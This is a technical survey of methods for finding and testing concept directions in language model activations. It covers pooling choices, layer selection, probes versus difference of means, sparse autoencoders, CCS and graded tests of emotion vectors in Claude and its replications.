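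In *PoolBench*, averaged over all concepts and three models, the AUROC was 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. The first token scored 0.50, as expected, since it comes before the text's content. These averages understate the differences between methods, because many concepts were either easy or nearly impossible for almost every method. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best method, which combines windows of tokens, beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

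No choice of token or pooling method is best in every case. Hazenoot and colleagues' most accurate probes used the last token for environmental sentences and the maximum for sentences about social issues and company governance. Performance on data like the training set may also be a poor guide to performance on other data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which studies probes for a model's uncertainty, found that the mean over a response and its last token performed similarly well on data like the training set, but the mean performed better on other data.

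### The signal in the highest scores

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) argue for the maximum in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. They used images and texts in which people had marked where a concept appears. They compared tokens inside the marked places with tokens from images or texts that lacked the concept (in an image, a token is a small patch). They measured separation as the share of the first group that scored above the 98th percentile of the second. Without any separation, this share would be 2%.

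In OpenSurfaces, a set of photographs with labelled surfaces, the share of tokens inside marked places that scored above the unrelated ones rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle ones. Even at its peak, this share averaged only about 40%, so the scores of most marked tokens overlapped with those of unrelated ones. A small group of marked tokens, which Goldberg and colleagues call SuperActivators, scored far above the rest. Some of the overlap may come from the labels, since a marked passage about joy also contains words such as "the".

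Most photographs with a concept had at least one token above the 98th percentile. This is weak evidence by itself, because 2% of the tokens in unrelated photographs pass the same mark, and a photograph can have hundreds of tokens. The better evidence is a detection test with higher thresholds. Goldberg and colleagues computed one score per image or text in several ways, chose the layer and threshold on validation data, and measured F1 on test data. These are their results for linear classifiers on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision:

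| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (photographs) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions (emotional texts) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Using the last token worked about as well as using a random one. Detection of most concepts was best when only the top 5 to 10% of the marked tokens exceeded the threshold for the maximum. A lower threshold let in more genuine tokens but also too many unrelated ones. The choice of threshold made little difference, however, for features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe each activation with a few active features.

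Goldberg and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Attention is the step in which each token takes in information from others. They analyse a simplified attention unit that both reads and writes along the concept direction, and prove that the gap Δ between two tokens' scores grows from one layer to the next:

Δ_next = (1 + λγV) Δ

Here λ is how strongly the unit writes along the direction, γ is how strongly it reads along it, and V is a weighted variance of the scores. When a few scores are already much higher than the rest, the gaps near the top grow fastest. After enough repetitions the effect reverses, because attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences disappear. The theory does not explain why a few tokens score higher to begin with.

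These results seem to conflict with *PoolBench*, where the maximum did slightly worse than the mean. But *PoolBench* takes the maximum of the activations, and many of its concepts, such as academic tone, run through a whole passage. Goldberg and colleagues take the maximum of the scores and look for concepts that may occupy a small part of an image or text.

A weakness of the maximum is that it tends to rise with text length. If each unrelated token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the threshold, a text of 100 such tokens triggers a false alarm about 10% of the time, and a text of 1,000 about 63% of the time. If the positives in a test are longer than the negatives, the maximum will separate them even along a meaningless direction.

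### Picking the best layer

Choosing the layer on the test texts makes the separation look larger than it is. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared language models' numerical ratings of their own states with scores along directions for four contrasts, such as sad against happy and bored against interested. For each contrast in each of eight models, they picked the layer with the largest d on the 40 short test texts, 20 per pole. The paper discloses this choice and calls the resulting d values, which ranged from 1.54 to 6.29, "optimistic".

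Choosing the layer with the highest d can inflate the measured separation. For a rough estimate, suppose the true d is 1.5 at each of 30 layers. With 20 texts per pole, the standard error at one layer is about 0.36. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest d would average about 2.2. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors largely coincide. It could matter for the lowest values that Martorell and Bianchi report, but it can't explain a d of 6.29.

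They also tested new texts by telling each model to respond in, say, the happiest way possible, removing the instruction from the context, and scoring the response. Responses written under the instruction for the high pole scored higher than those written under the opposite instruction in all 32 combinations of model and contrast, and the difference was statistically significant in 31.

The usual remedy is to choose the layer using validation texts, as Goldberg and colleagues did. *PoolBench* also had to compare methods fairly, and the best layer for one method may not suit another. It chose each model's layer on training data, using only the plain mean, and then found that the methods ranked almost the same at the other candidate layers.

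### When one coordinate dominates

A score adds up contributions from thousands of coordinates, and one of them can outweigh the rest. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first carries the concept, with a gap of 2 between the averages of positives and negatives and a standard deviation of 1. The second is unrelated to the concept and has a standard deviation of 100. With 20 examples on each side, the averages of the second coordinate will typically differ by about 30 by chance. The difference of means is then roughly (2, 30), which points almost entirely along the irrelevant coordinate. On new examples, d along this direction is close to zero and can be negative by chance.

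Martorell and Bianchi found this problem in Gemma 3, a family of Google models in which one coordinate accounts for a large share of the variance. With the plain difference of means, the separation between the poles collapsed or reversed across whole ranges of layers. They fixed this by dividing each coordinate of the difference by its variance within the poles. In the toy example, this changes the difference from (2, 30) to (2, 0.003), and d on new examples rises to nearly 2.

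A large coordinate's influence can vary by token. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found one coordinate in Llama-3.1 that held 32% of the variance at tokens within the text but had little influence at the token where the study read the model's decision. Researchers therefore need to check for dominant coordinates at the token positions where they compute the scores.

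### When effect size and AUROC disagree

The self-harm study shows that the choice of measure can change which layer appears to separate the examples best. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros used two balanced sets of 400 and 600 posts and read the last token at every layer of four small models. At each layer they trained a probe and measured its cross-validated AUROC. They also computed the difference of means and measured d along it. In Llama 3.2-3B, on the larger set, d peaked at 2.20 at layer 14 of 28. The probe's AUROC kept rising until layer 27, where it reached 0.972 and d was 2.08.

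The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Gemma-3-4B had the highest AUROC on the smaller set (0.817) and nearly the highest on the larger one (0.969), but the lowest d on both (0.71 and 1.18). AUROC was measured along the probe's direction and d along the difference of means. If scores are normally distributed, Gemma's d of 1.18 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80, far below the probe's 0.969. For Llama 3.2-3B at layer 27, d corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93, closer to the probe's 0.972. The probe therefore found a much better direction than the difference of means in Gemma, but only a slightly better one in Llama.

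Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma spreads information about self-harm over many dimensions, which a probe can combine. The low d could also come from the dominant coordinate that Martorell and Bianchi describe. Gemma-3-4B belongs to the affected family, its raw gap of 6,767 was very large, and the self-harm study did not rescale the coordinates. Recomputing d after dividing each coordinate of the difference by its variance would help distinguish between these explanations. If d rose to the level of the other models, the low value would reflect the scale of one coordinate rather than how Gemma represents self-harm.

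## Does it matter how the direction is computed?

The method used to compute the direction can change the test result, as it did for Gemma in the self-harm study. Two methods can also produce very different directions that rank the examples almost equally well, so the test result barely changes.

### Five objectives

The table gives the objectives of five common methods. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability. In the rows on pairs, h and h′ are the mean-centred activations of a pair's two members, such as the same question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no".

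| Method | What it needs | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Labels | Find the v and b that minimise Σ ‖h − b − tv‖², where t is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives |
| Logistic regression | Labels | Find the w and b that maximise Σ log p(correct label), where p(positive) = σ(w · h + b) |
| Top principal component of pair differences | Pairs | Find the unit vector u that maximises Σ (u · (h − h′))² |
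| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Pairs | Find the θ that minimises Σ [(p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′, 1 − p, 1 − p′)²], where p = σ(θ · h) and p′ = σ(θ · h′) |
| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled text | Minimise Σ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features), where ĥ is the reconstruction of h |

The methods that use pairs require only that the two members have opposite values, so nobody has to label which of the two answers is true. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need pairs. It learns thousands of features, and researchers match them to concepts afterwards. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds in proportion to that activity when it rebuilds the activation.

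### Separating the classes or following the concept

Logistic regression finds a direction that predicts labels from activations, while the difference of means is the change in the average activation from one label to the other. The two directions can differ when noise is correlated across coordinates.

Suppose the negatives average (0, 0) and the positives average (2, 0), so the concept changes only the first coordinate. Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because an unrelated property, such as text length, raises both. The difference of means points along (1, 0). Along that direction, d is 2, and the AUROC is 0.92 if the scores are normally distributed.

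A classifier can do better by also using the second coordinate. If it gives the first coordinate a weight of 1 and the second a weight of k, the gap between the group means stays at 2, because the second coordinate has the same average in both groups. The variance of the score within each group is

1 + 2(0.8)k + k²,

which is smallest at k = −0.8, where it equals 0.36. The standard deviation is then 0.6, d rises to 3.33 and the AUROC to 0.99. With enough data, logistic regression settles on this direction, (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees away from the difference of means.

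The second coordinate alone carries no information about the concept, but it helps estimate how much of the first coordinate is noise. A negative at (1.5, 1.5) scores 1.5 along (1, 0), close to a typical positive, but only 0.3 with the weights (1, −0.8). The direction (1, −0.8) best separates the classes, but the concept varies along (1, 0). Moving an activation along (1, −0.8) therefore also lowers its second coordinate, which adding the concept would not do.

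In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction from brain imaging research to concept activation vectors. They proved that noise of this kind tilts the weights of logistic regression and of support vector machines (classifiers that maximise the margin between the classes), unless the noise runs parallel or at right angles to the concept. They also added concepts to images, for example by stamping a time on photographs of skin, so that they could run the same image with and without the concept and treat the change in activations as the true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of the image recognition network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, although the classifier separated the images better. The difference of means was closer partly by definition, since the "true" direction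 is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept.

Their test of unlearning is more independent. They trained VGG16 on skin images in which only melanomas carried a timestamp, and the network learned to rely on it. Its accuracy was 82% on clean images but 28% when every image had a timestamp. They then trained it further while penalizing sensitivity to the concept direction. Accuracy on the timestamped images rose to between 30 and 37% when the direction came from a classifier, and to 69% when it was the difference of means. With the difference of means, accuracy on clean images was 80%. Its advantage was much smaller in three other networks, where the best classifier direction came within five percentage points of it. Pahde and colleagues also say that classifier weights may be better when the task is only to decide whether a concept is present.

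### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these methods on the same examples, using two layers each of two instruction-tuned Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it sampled 500 concepts from a public list of machine-written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. This should have favoured the autoencoders, since every concept was supposed to describe one of their features.

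Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives by answering random instructions while working in the concept. The ordinary negatives were the usual answers of the Gemma model under study to other instructions, and all concepts shared them. The test set also had near misses, in which GPT-4o-mini used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

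To measure steering, Wu and colleagues added each direction to the activations while the model answered ten instructions per concept. They used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to evaluate it. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings. The table shows averages over both models and all layers.

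| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
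| Top principal component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Top principal component of the positives | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Fine-tuning (three variants) | – | 0.615–0.741 |

Two further detection methods, based on gradients, did worse than chance. The differences between the top three detection methods were not statistically significant.

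The difference of means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. This may be because the probe's weights partly serve to cancel noise, although the experiment did not test that explanation. Principal components did poorly at both tasks, probably because they follow whatever varies most. The random pairs are a weak test of pair differences, since the two members of a pair differ in much more than the concept, and in about half the pairs they have the same label.

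Detection with the autoencoders depended heavily on how the feature was chosen. Picking the feature that best separated the training examples raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering. Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores at least partly to the descriptions, which are often about single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

The high detection scores warrant some caution, because word counts alone reached 0.914. The positives and the ordinary negatives also came from different models, so a direction could score higher by recognising which model wrote the text. The near misses limit this shortcut, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both them and the positives. The methods differed more when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means and from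 0.88 to 0.53 for word counts.

### Better ways to choose autoencoder features

Later work has mostly improved the steering results of sparse autoencoders. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that features responding to a concept in the input often do little to produce it in the output. They amplified each feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and measured how much more probable the feature's associated words became. Keeping only features with a large effect raised the steering score in Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. ReFT-r1 had scored 0.630 and 0.401 at these layers. Wu and colleagues had reported only 0.191 and 0.140 for unfiltered features in AxBench, so part of the improvement over AxBench came from the rerun rather than the filtering.

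This comparison favours the autoencoders, because dropping a feature also drops its concept, while the averages for the other methods cover all 500 concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) allows for this by plotting the steering score against the share of concepts kept. In Gemma-2-2B, the paper's own filter gave an area under this curve 23.2% higher than no filter and 30.5% higher than the filter of Arad and colleagues. By these figures, the older filter did about 6% worse than no filter, at least in this smaller model. A different filter, based on how a feature changes the model's confidence in the next token, raised average steering scores in all three models tested in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

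Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched features to these tags and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting. But tags such as "baseball" are also simpler than many AxBench descriptions, and prompting scored higher on them too. The study therefore shows that autoencoders contain some features that steer well, but it doesn't show that they contain one for any concept a researcher might choose.

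The detection ranking has changed less. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides activation space into regions around examples and picks one region per concept. It reached an AUROC of 0.937 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.911 for the best autoencoder features. At the same layer, the difference of means and the probe both scored 0.946 in AxBench. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), the best existing coordinate of a representation separated labelled texts better than features from newly trained autoencoders in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18 AUROC. These autoencoders had only 1,024 features, so larger ones might do better.

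### When a probe beats concept vectors

In Hazenoot and colleagues' study of company reports and news articles, a trained probe clearly did better than concept vectors. People had labelled 2,000 sentences each for the environment, social issues and company governance. The concept vectors came from a Recursive Feature Machine, which trains a non-linear predictor of the label and then finds the directions along which the predictor's output changes most.

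Hazenoot and colleagues found that when both methods used the same 1,000 training and 500 test sentences, the probe was more accurate than the strongest concept vector in all twelve combinations of model and subject, by 4.3 percentage points on average. They had expected the concept vectors to be more accurate. The difference was statistically significant in five of the twelve combinations. In seven of the twelve, a probe trained on only 100 sentences matched the concept vector trained on all 1,000.

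The probe method trains one linear classifier per layer and then another to combine their outputs, whereas the concept-vector method averages similarities over the layers. Some of the probe method's advantage may come from learning how much weight to give each layer, so this comparison does not show that a single probe direction is better than a single concept vector.

The probe was also less accurate than classifiers that other researchers had fine-tuned for these subjects. Its best accuracies were 95.1%, 92.2% and 86.4%, compared with 95.7%, 93.4% and 89.7% for theirs. On governance, a classifier based on word and phrase frequencies reached 85.6%, so most of the probe's accuracy there does not require a language model's activations.

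### Searching for truth without truth labels

CCS looks for a direction that gives a statement and its opposite probabilities that add up to one. Researchers developed it to find out whether a model represents truth, without using human judgements of what is true to find the direction. Replacing θ with −θ leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true".

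Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran CCS from 30 random starting points on nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. On statements about which country a city is in, CCS was 99% accurate every time. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the starting point.

The first of the loss's two terms, (p + p′ − 1)², rewards consistency. The second is usually said to rule out the trivial solution in which every probability is 0.5. Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution in other ways, by fixing the length of θ and removing directions in which the data did not vary. Accuracy on the city statements was still only 67% without the second term, but it was 98% with the second term alone.

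They explain this by the variance of the activations. Along a direction in which the activations barely vary, every probability is close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about one whatever the direction represents. The second term pushes the search towards directions with more variance, where consistency is harder to achieve by accident. Schouten and Bloem therefore measure consistency relative to variance. One version of their method finds the unit vector u that maximises

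−Σ (u · h)(u · h′).

A pair adds to this sum when its members fall on opposite sides of zero, and adds more the further they are from zero. Finding the direction is an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and needs no random starting point. Accuracy matched CCS's where CCS was reliable, and elsewhere mostly fell between CCS's best and worst runs. Accuracy on SNLI was 82%.

Schouten and Bloem's method also avoids a weakness of the top principal component of pair differences, which can follow a direction of high overall variance even if the two members of each pair do not fall on opposite sides. When they took activations at the full stop after each city statement, the top component was only 51% accurate, compared with 97% for the second component and 99% for their method. However, their method cannot distinguish the separating direction from the direction of variation, because its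 equations give the same answer for both.

The method returns a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly it contrasts the pairs. One large eigenvalue suggests the pairs isolate a single property, and several suggest they differ in more than one way. This helped explain why CCS was usually close to chance on COPA, a dataset that asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect. Two eigenvalues stood out there. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the top direction followed sentiment. "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best CCS run at 68%, but they needed the labels to discover this.

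## Do examples with more of the concept score higher?

Many concepts come in degrees. A break-in is more frightening than an odd noise in the attic, so if a direction represents fear, the break-in should score higher on it than the noise, and both should score higher than a recipe. Testing this requires graded examples, which have an intended order instead of two labels.

### Measuring order with rank correlation

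Suppose a researcher writes five messages, from least to most frightening, and scores them along a direction for fear.

| "My sister is …" | Intended rank | Score | Rank of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten minutes late | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| two hours late | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| late and not answering her phone | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| missing since yesterday | 4 | 1.5 | 5 |
| missing, and the police have found her car | 5 | 1.4 | 4 |

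If the researcher had simply labelled the two "missing" messages positive and the three "late" ones negative, the AUROC would be 1. A random order of the five scores would pass this two-class test one time in ten, because 12 of the 120 possible orders separate the two groups perfectly. It would pass the graded test, which requires all five messages to be in the intended order, one time in 120.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how far the examples are from their intended places. With n examples, no ties, and d as the difference between an example's two ranks, the formula is

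ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Four of the messages are one place off, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares the examples two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the intended order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs.

Two of the ten pairs are reversed, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both measures run from −1 for the exact reverse of the intended order to 1 for a perfect match, and average zero for random orders.

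The two measures weight mistakes differently. If the third message had scored lowest and the others had kept their intended order, two pairs would still be reversed and τ would still be 0.6. But ρ would drop to 0.7, because the third message would be two places off and ρ squares these errors, which makes larger ones count more. If there are only two grades and we leave out pairs with the same grade, Kendall's τ equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

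A short series can produce a strong correlation by chance. With five examples, 28 of the 120 possible orders (23%) give a ρ of at least 0.7 or at most −0.7.

A direction can also fail a graded test and still be a good detector, because a network might represent which emotion a text expresses without representing how strong it is. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of emotional texts that avoid emotion words, includes examples that could distinguish these cases. For example, it has a story of peak rage and a milder counterpart about irritation that builds up over a workday. The first should score higher along a direction for anger if the network represents intensity, but about the same if the network only sorts texts into categories. The paper makes these predictions but does not test them.

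### How Anthropic built 171 emotion vectors

In their April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues tested in several ways whether examples with more of a concept score higher. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told Claude to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances, and never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym.

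The first version of an emotion's vector, v_e, is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all 171 emotions. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of topic.

These vectors sometimes responded to properties of a text that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran Claude on dialogues written to be free of emotion and computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions of greatest variation. They took as many components p₁, p₂, … as they needed to account for half the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector:

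v_e′ = v_e − Σ (pᵢ · v_e) pᵢ.

If activations vary a lot along a direction when the text has no emotion, that direction probably carries something else, such as whether the text is code. Subtracting it could also remove part of the emotion if the direction carries both. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the subtraction smoothed out some fluctuations between tokens and that their qualitative findings held without it.

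### One example, many directions

A graded test ranks examples by their scores along one direction. Researchers can also compare a single example's scores along several directions. For instance, a message about a burglar should score higher along "afraid" than along "proud" or "calm".

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 user messages, each meant to suggest one emotion without naming it. In the message for "sad", the user's dog has died after fourteen years. In the one for "afraid", somebody is breaking into the user's apartment and the phone battery is almost empty. They computed the cosine similarity between each message's activation and the vectors for all 12 emotions. The high values were mostly between messages and their intended emotions.

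Cosine similarity removes differences in vector length, but scores from different directions may still not be comparable, because a direction can score high on every message. Suppose "loving" scores 0.06 on the burglary message and averages 0.06 over all messages, while "afraid" scores 0.05 on the burglary message and averages −0.01. "Loving" ranks first on the burglary message, although only "afraid" scores above its average there. Subtracting each direction's average over all messages would correct this.

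The problem arises here because all 12 messages activated the "loving" vector. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude was preparing a sympathetic reply. This is plausible because they measured the activation at the last token before the reply. But the activation could also be a constant offset at that token, present for any message. Scores for unemotional requests would help distinguish between these explanations.

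The test is harder when the competing directions are similar. These 12 emotions are fairly distinct, but with all 171 included, near-synonyms would often score so closely that either could come first. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated part of the study on Google's Gemma 2 27B and found a cosine similarity of 0.987 between the vectors for "afraid" and "scared". A fair test on the full list would have to accept any close synonym, or require only that the correct emotion rank near the top.

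The messages also contain emotional language, even though they avoid the target word. The one for "loving" includes "grateful", and the one for "guilty" includes "I feel terrible". A direction that responded only to such words could do well on some of the messages.

### Changing only the number

Sofroniew and colleagues kept the wording constant by writing templates in which only a number changes. One is "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", where X ranges from safe to dangerous doses. They report that as the dose increases, the score along "afraid" rises and the score along "calm" falls.

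The prompts have the same topic, the same sentence structure and almost the same words, so these can't explain the trend, although they could explain the result for the 12 messages. The number's emotional meaning depends on the rest of the sentence, since 8,000 is alarming as a dose in milligrams but harmless as a number of steps.

If every template described a worse situation as its number grew, a direction that tracked only the size of the number would pass them all. Some templates therefore need to describe a better situation as the number grows, and some appear to. According to *What Happens Inside Claude When It Decides to Blackmail Someone* (2026), a recorded discussion of the study, other templates concern how long a startup's money will last, a missing dog, and the pass rate in an exam. More months of money and a higher pass rate are good news, so the "afraid" score should fall as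 those numbers rise. The score for a direction that tracked numerical size would rise instead, so that direction would fail on these two templates.

A related experiment shows where in the network the difference arises. The user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for more. At the digit that differs, scores on the "terrified" direction show no systematic difference in the early layers. In later layers the score is higher for the larger dose, most clearly at the token just before Claude's reply. The user's words are cheerful in both versions, so the higher score doesn't come from the tone of the message.

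A direction that tracked only good and bad news would still pass every template in the number test, because fear and sadness should mostly rise with bad news while happiness and calm fall. To show that "afraid" stands for fear in particular, the test would need templates in which fear and sadness differ. One could vary how long a dog has been missing, since an hour would mainly cause worry and three years would mainly cause grief.

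A perfect rank correlation isn't always the right target. If 500 mg and 1,000 mg of a drug are both safe doses, the larger is hardly more alarming, so a score that measures danger should stay roughly flat over the safe doses and then climb. A score that rises evenly from the smallest dose may partly reflect the size of the number in the text.

### Ordering by the model's own preferences

A model can also supply the grades. Sofroniew and colleagues took 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud the elderly, and asked Claude to choose between them in pairs. They used these choices to compute an Elo rating for each activity, the kind of score that ranks chess players by their results. They then measured how strongly a description of each activity activated each emotion vector.

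Activities that scored higher along "blissful" tended to have higher preference ratings (Pearson's r = 0.71), and those that scored higher along "hostile" tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74). Most of this pattern seems to reflect how pleasant an emotion is. Emotions that a language model judged more pleasant tended to have more positive correlations with preference (correlation 0.76). The result is therefore better evidence for a general direction from unpleasant to pleasant than for 171 separate emotions.

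Steering moved the ratings in the same direction. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read the descriptions raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, a vector's steering effect correlated with its original correlation with preference at 0.85.

### The replication on Llama

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated these tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, and turned the plots into counts. The number test used six templates and four emotions ("afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm"), for a total of 24 trends. A first run used 30 emotions with 50 stories each, and the full run used 171 emotions and 1,200 stories, as the original did.

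| Measure | First run | Full run | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages for which the intended emotion ranks first | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Mean rank of the intended emotion | 3.17 | 1.33 | 6.5 |
| Trends with the expected sign | 6 of 7 | 19 of 24 | half |
| Trends with Spearman's ρ above 0.7 in size | 6 of 7 | 20 of 24 | depends on the series |

The mean rank shows how close the three misses were. A mean of 1.33 over 12 messages means the ranks add up to 16. Nine of them are 1, so the other three add up to 7 and must be 2, 2 and 3.

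Five of the 24 trends did not have the expected sign. Only four trends were weak, so at least one strong trend went in the wrong direction. Hong does not say which. The second count ignores the sign, so it includes strong trends in either direction.

Strong trends are also easier to get than they look, because if raising the number shifts the activation steadily one way, the score will rise or fall steadily along almost any direction, including a random one. Most of the evidence is therefore in whether each trend has the right sign. If the 24 signs were independent coin tosses, at least 19 would be right about once in 300 tries. But the four emotions in a template largely share a contrast between good and bad news. If their signs were always right or wrong together, there would be only six tosses, and at least five would be right about once in nine tries. The strength of the evidence lies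 between these figures, and adding templates would strengthen it more than adding emotions.

The axis in Hong's plots is labelled as cosine similarity but runs from −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine cannot lie outside the range from −1 to 1. Hong attributes the large values to the size of Llama's activations, but cosine similarity does not depend on size. The plotted values must be something else, such as dot products or standardised scores. If each direction's scores were rescaled by a different positive factor, the trends along each direction would stay the same, but the emotion that ranks first could change.

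### What twelve messages can't establish

The intended emotion ranked first for nine of the 12 messages, which is far above chance but gives only a rough estimate of how often it would rank first on new messages. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. That interval assumes the 12 messages are a random sample of the situations that matter, but Sofroniew and colleagues wrote them to be clear cases.

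With one message per emotion, the test provides very little evidence about any single vector. The "afraid" vector could rank first for the burglary message because it responds to crime, urgency or physical danger. Testing a second message, such as one about waiting for a medical result, might show this. The 12 messages also don't test the other 159 emotions.

Small changes can also shift the result. Hong reports a cosine similarity of 0.95 between the vectors from the first run and the full run, yet the number of messages whose intended emotion ranked first rose from six to nine. Hong attributes the increase to the larger number of stories. If that is the whole explanation, a modest change in the vectors altered the outcome for at least a quarter of the messages. Hong had also chosen Llama 3.1 8B because it did best among several models in the first run, on largely the same criteria. Choosing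 a model this way tends to favour it, but doesn't explain why it improved in the full run.

### A reversed steering result

The preference test partly carried over to Llama. "Hostile" correlated with the ratings at −0.71, close to the figure for Claude, and "content" correlated at 0.70. In steering, however, the sign was reversed. The steering effects correlated with the original correlations at −0.962 instead of 0.85, and only three of the 35 vectors shifted the ratings in the expected direction. The shifts were also tiny, with "content" lowering the ratings by 4.6 points and "hostile" raising them by 0.7.

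The reversed result passed Hong's criterion for this correlation, which tested only its size, but failed a separate criterion for the signs. An ordering test needs a predicted sign, because a fully reversed order is as much evidence against the claim as a perfect order is for it.

Hong argues that pleasant emotions made Llama reject the harmful and unpleasant activities much more strongly, which outweighed a rise in its ratings of the others. In the first run, which left out the harmful activities, all ten vectors shifted the ratings as expected. But Claude's ratings covered the same eight categories of activity and did not reverse. Hong also steered at a single layer two thirds of the way through the network, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered at a range of middle layers and found that steering elsewhere had little effect. This difference could explain why Llama's shifts were so small,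 but not why they were so consistently reversed.

### Which axes held up in Gemma

Hollowell's September 2026 replication left out steering and tested whether the emotion vectors are arranged the way people would arrange the emotions. This is an ordering test in which the graded items are the emotions. The replication used Gemma 2 27B, a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new set of 205,200 stories to the original design, so the results describe how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it.

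Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, or how pleasant they are, and their arousal, or how activated a person is. Rage and excitement are high in arousal, and gloom and serenity are low. Hollowell computed the principal components of the 171 vectors and, for the 45 emotions that have human ratings, compared those ratings with the emotions' positions along the components.

| Axis | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | 95% interval for Gemma |
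|---|---|---|---|
| First component and valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.85 |
| Second component and arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.80 |

Hollowell counts only the valence axis as replicated, even though the arousal axis's correlation was almost identical to Claude's. Both axes replicate on the correlations alone, and none of 5,000 random reassignments of the ratings to the emotions matched either one. But Hollowell also required each axis to remain stable when the set of emotions or the layer changed, and only valence did. The arousal axis appeared in the late layers, and only when the calculation included all 171 emotions. When Hollowell recomputed the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, the second component no longer followed arousal.

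Part of the valence order is present before the network processes any context. In the fixed vectors Gemma assigns to input tokens, the correlation with human ratings was already 0.48 for valence, but only 0.18 for arousal. A good valence order is therefore weaker evidence that the network has understood a situation than a good arousal order would be.

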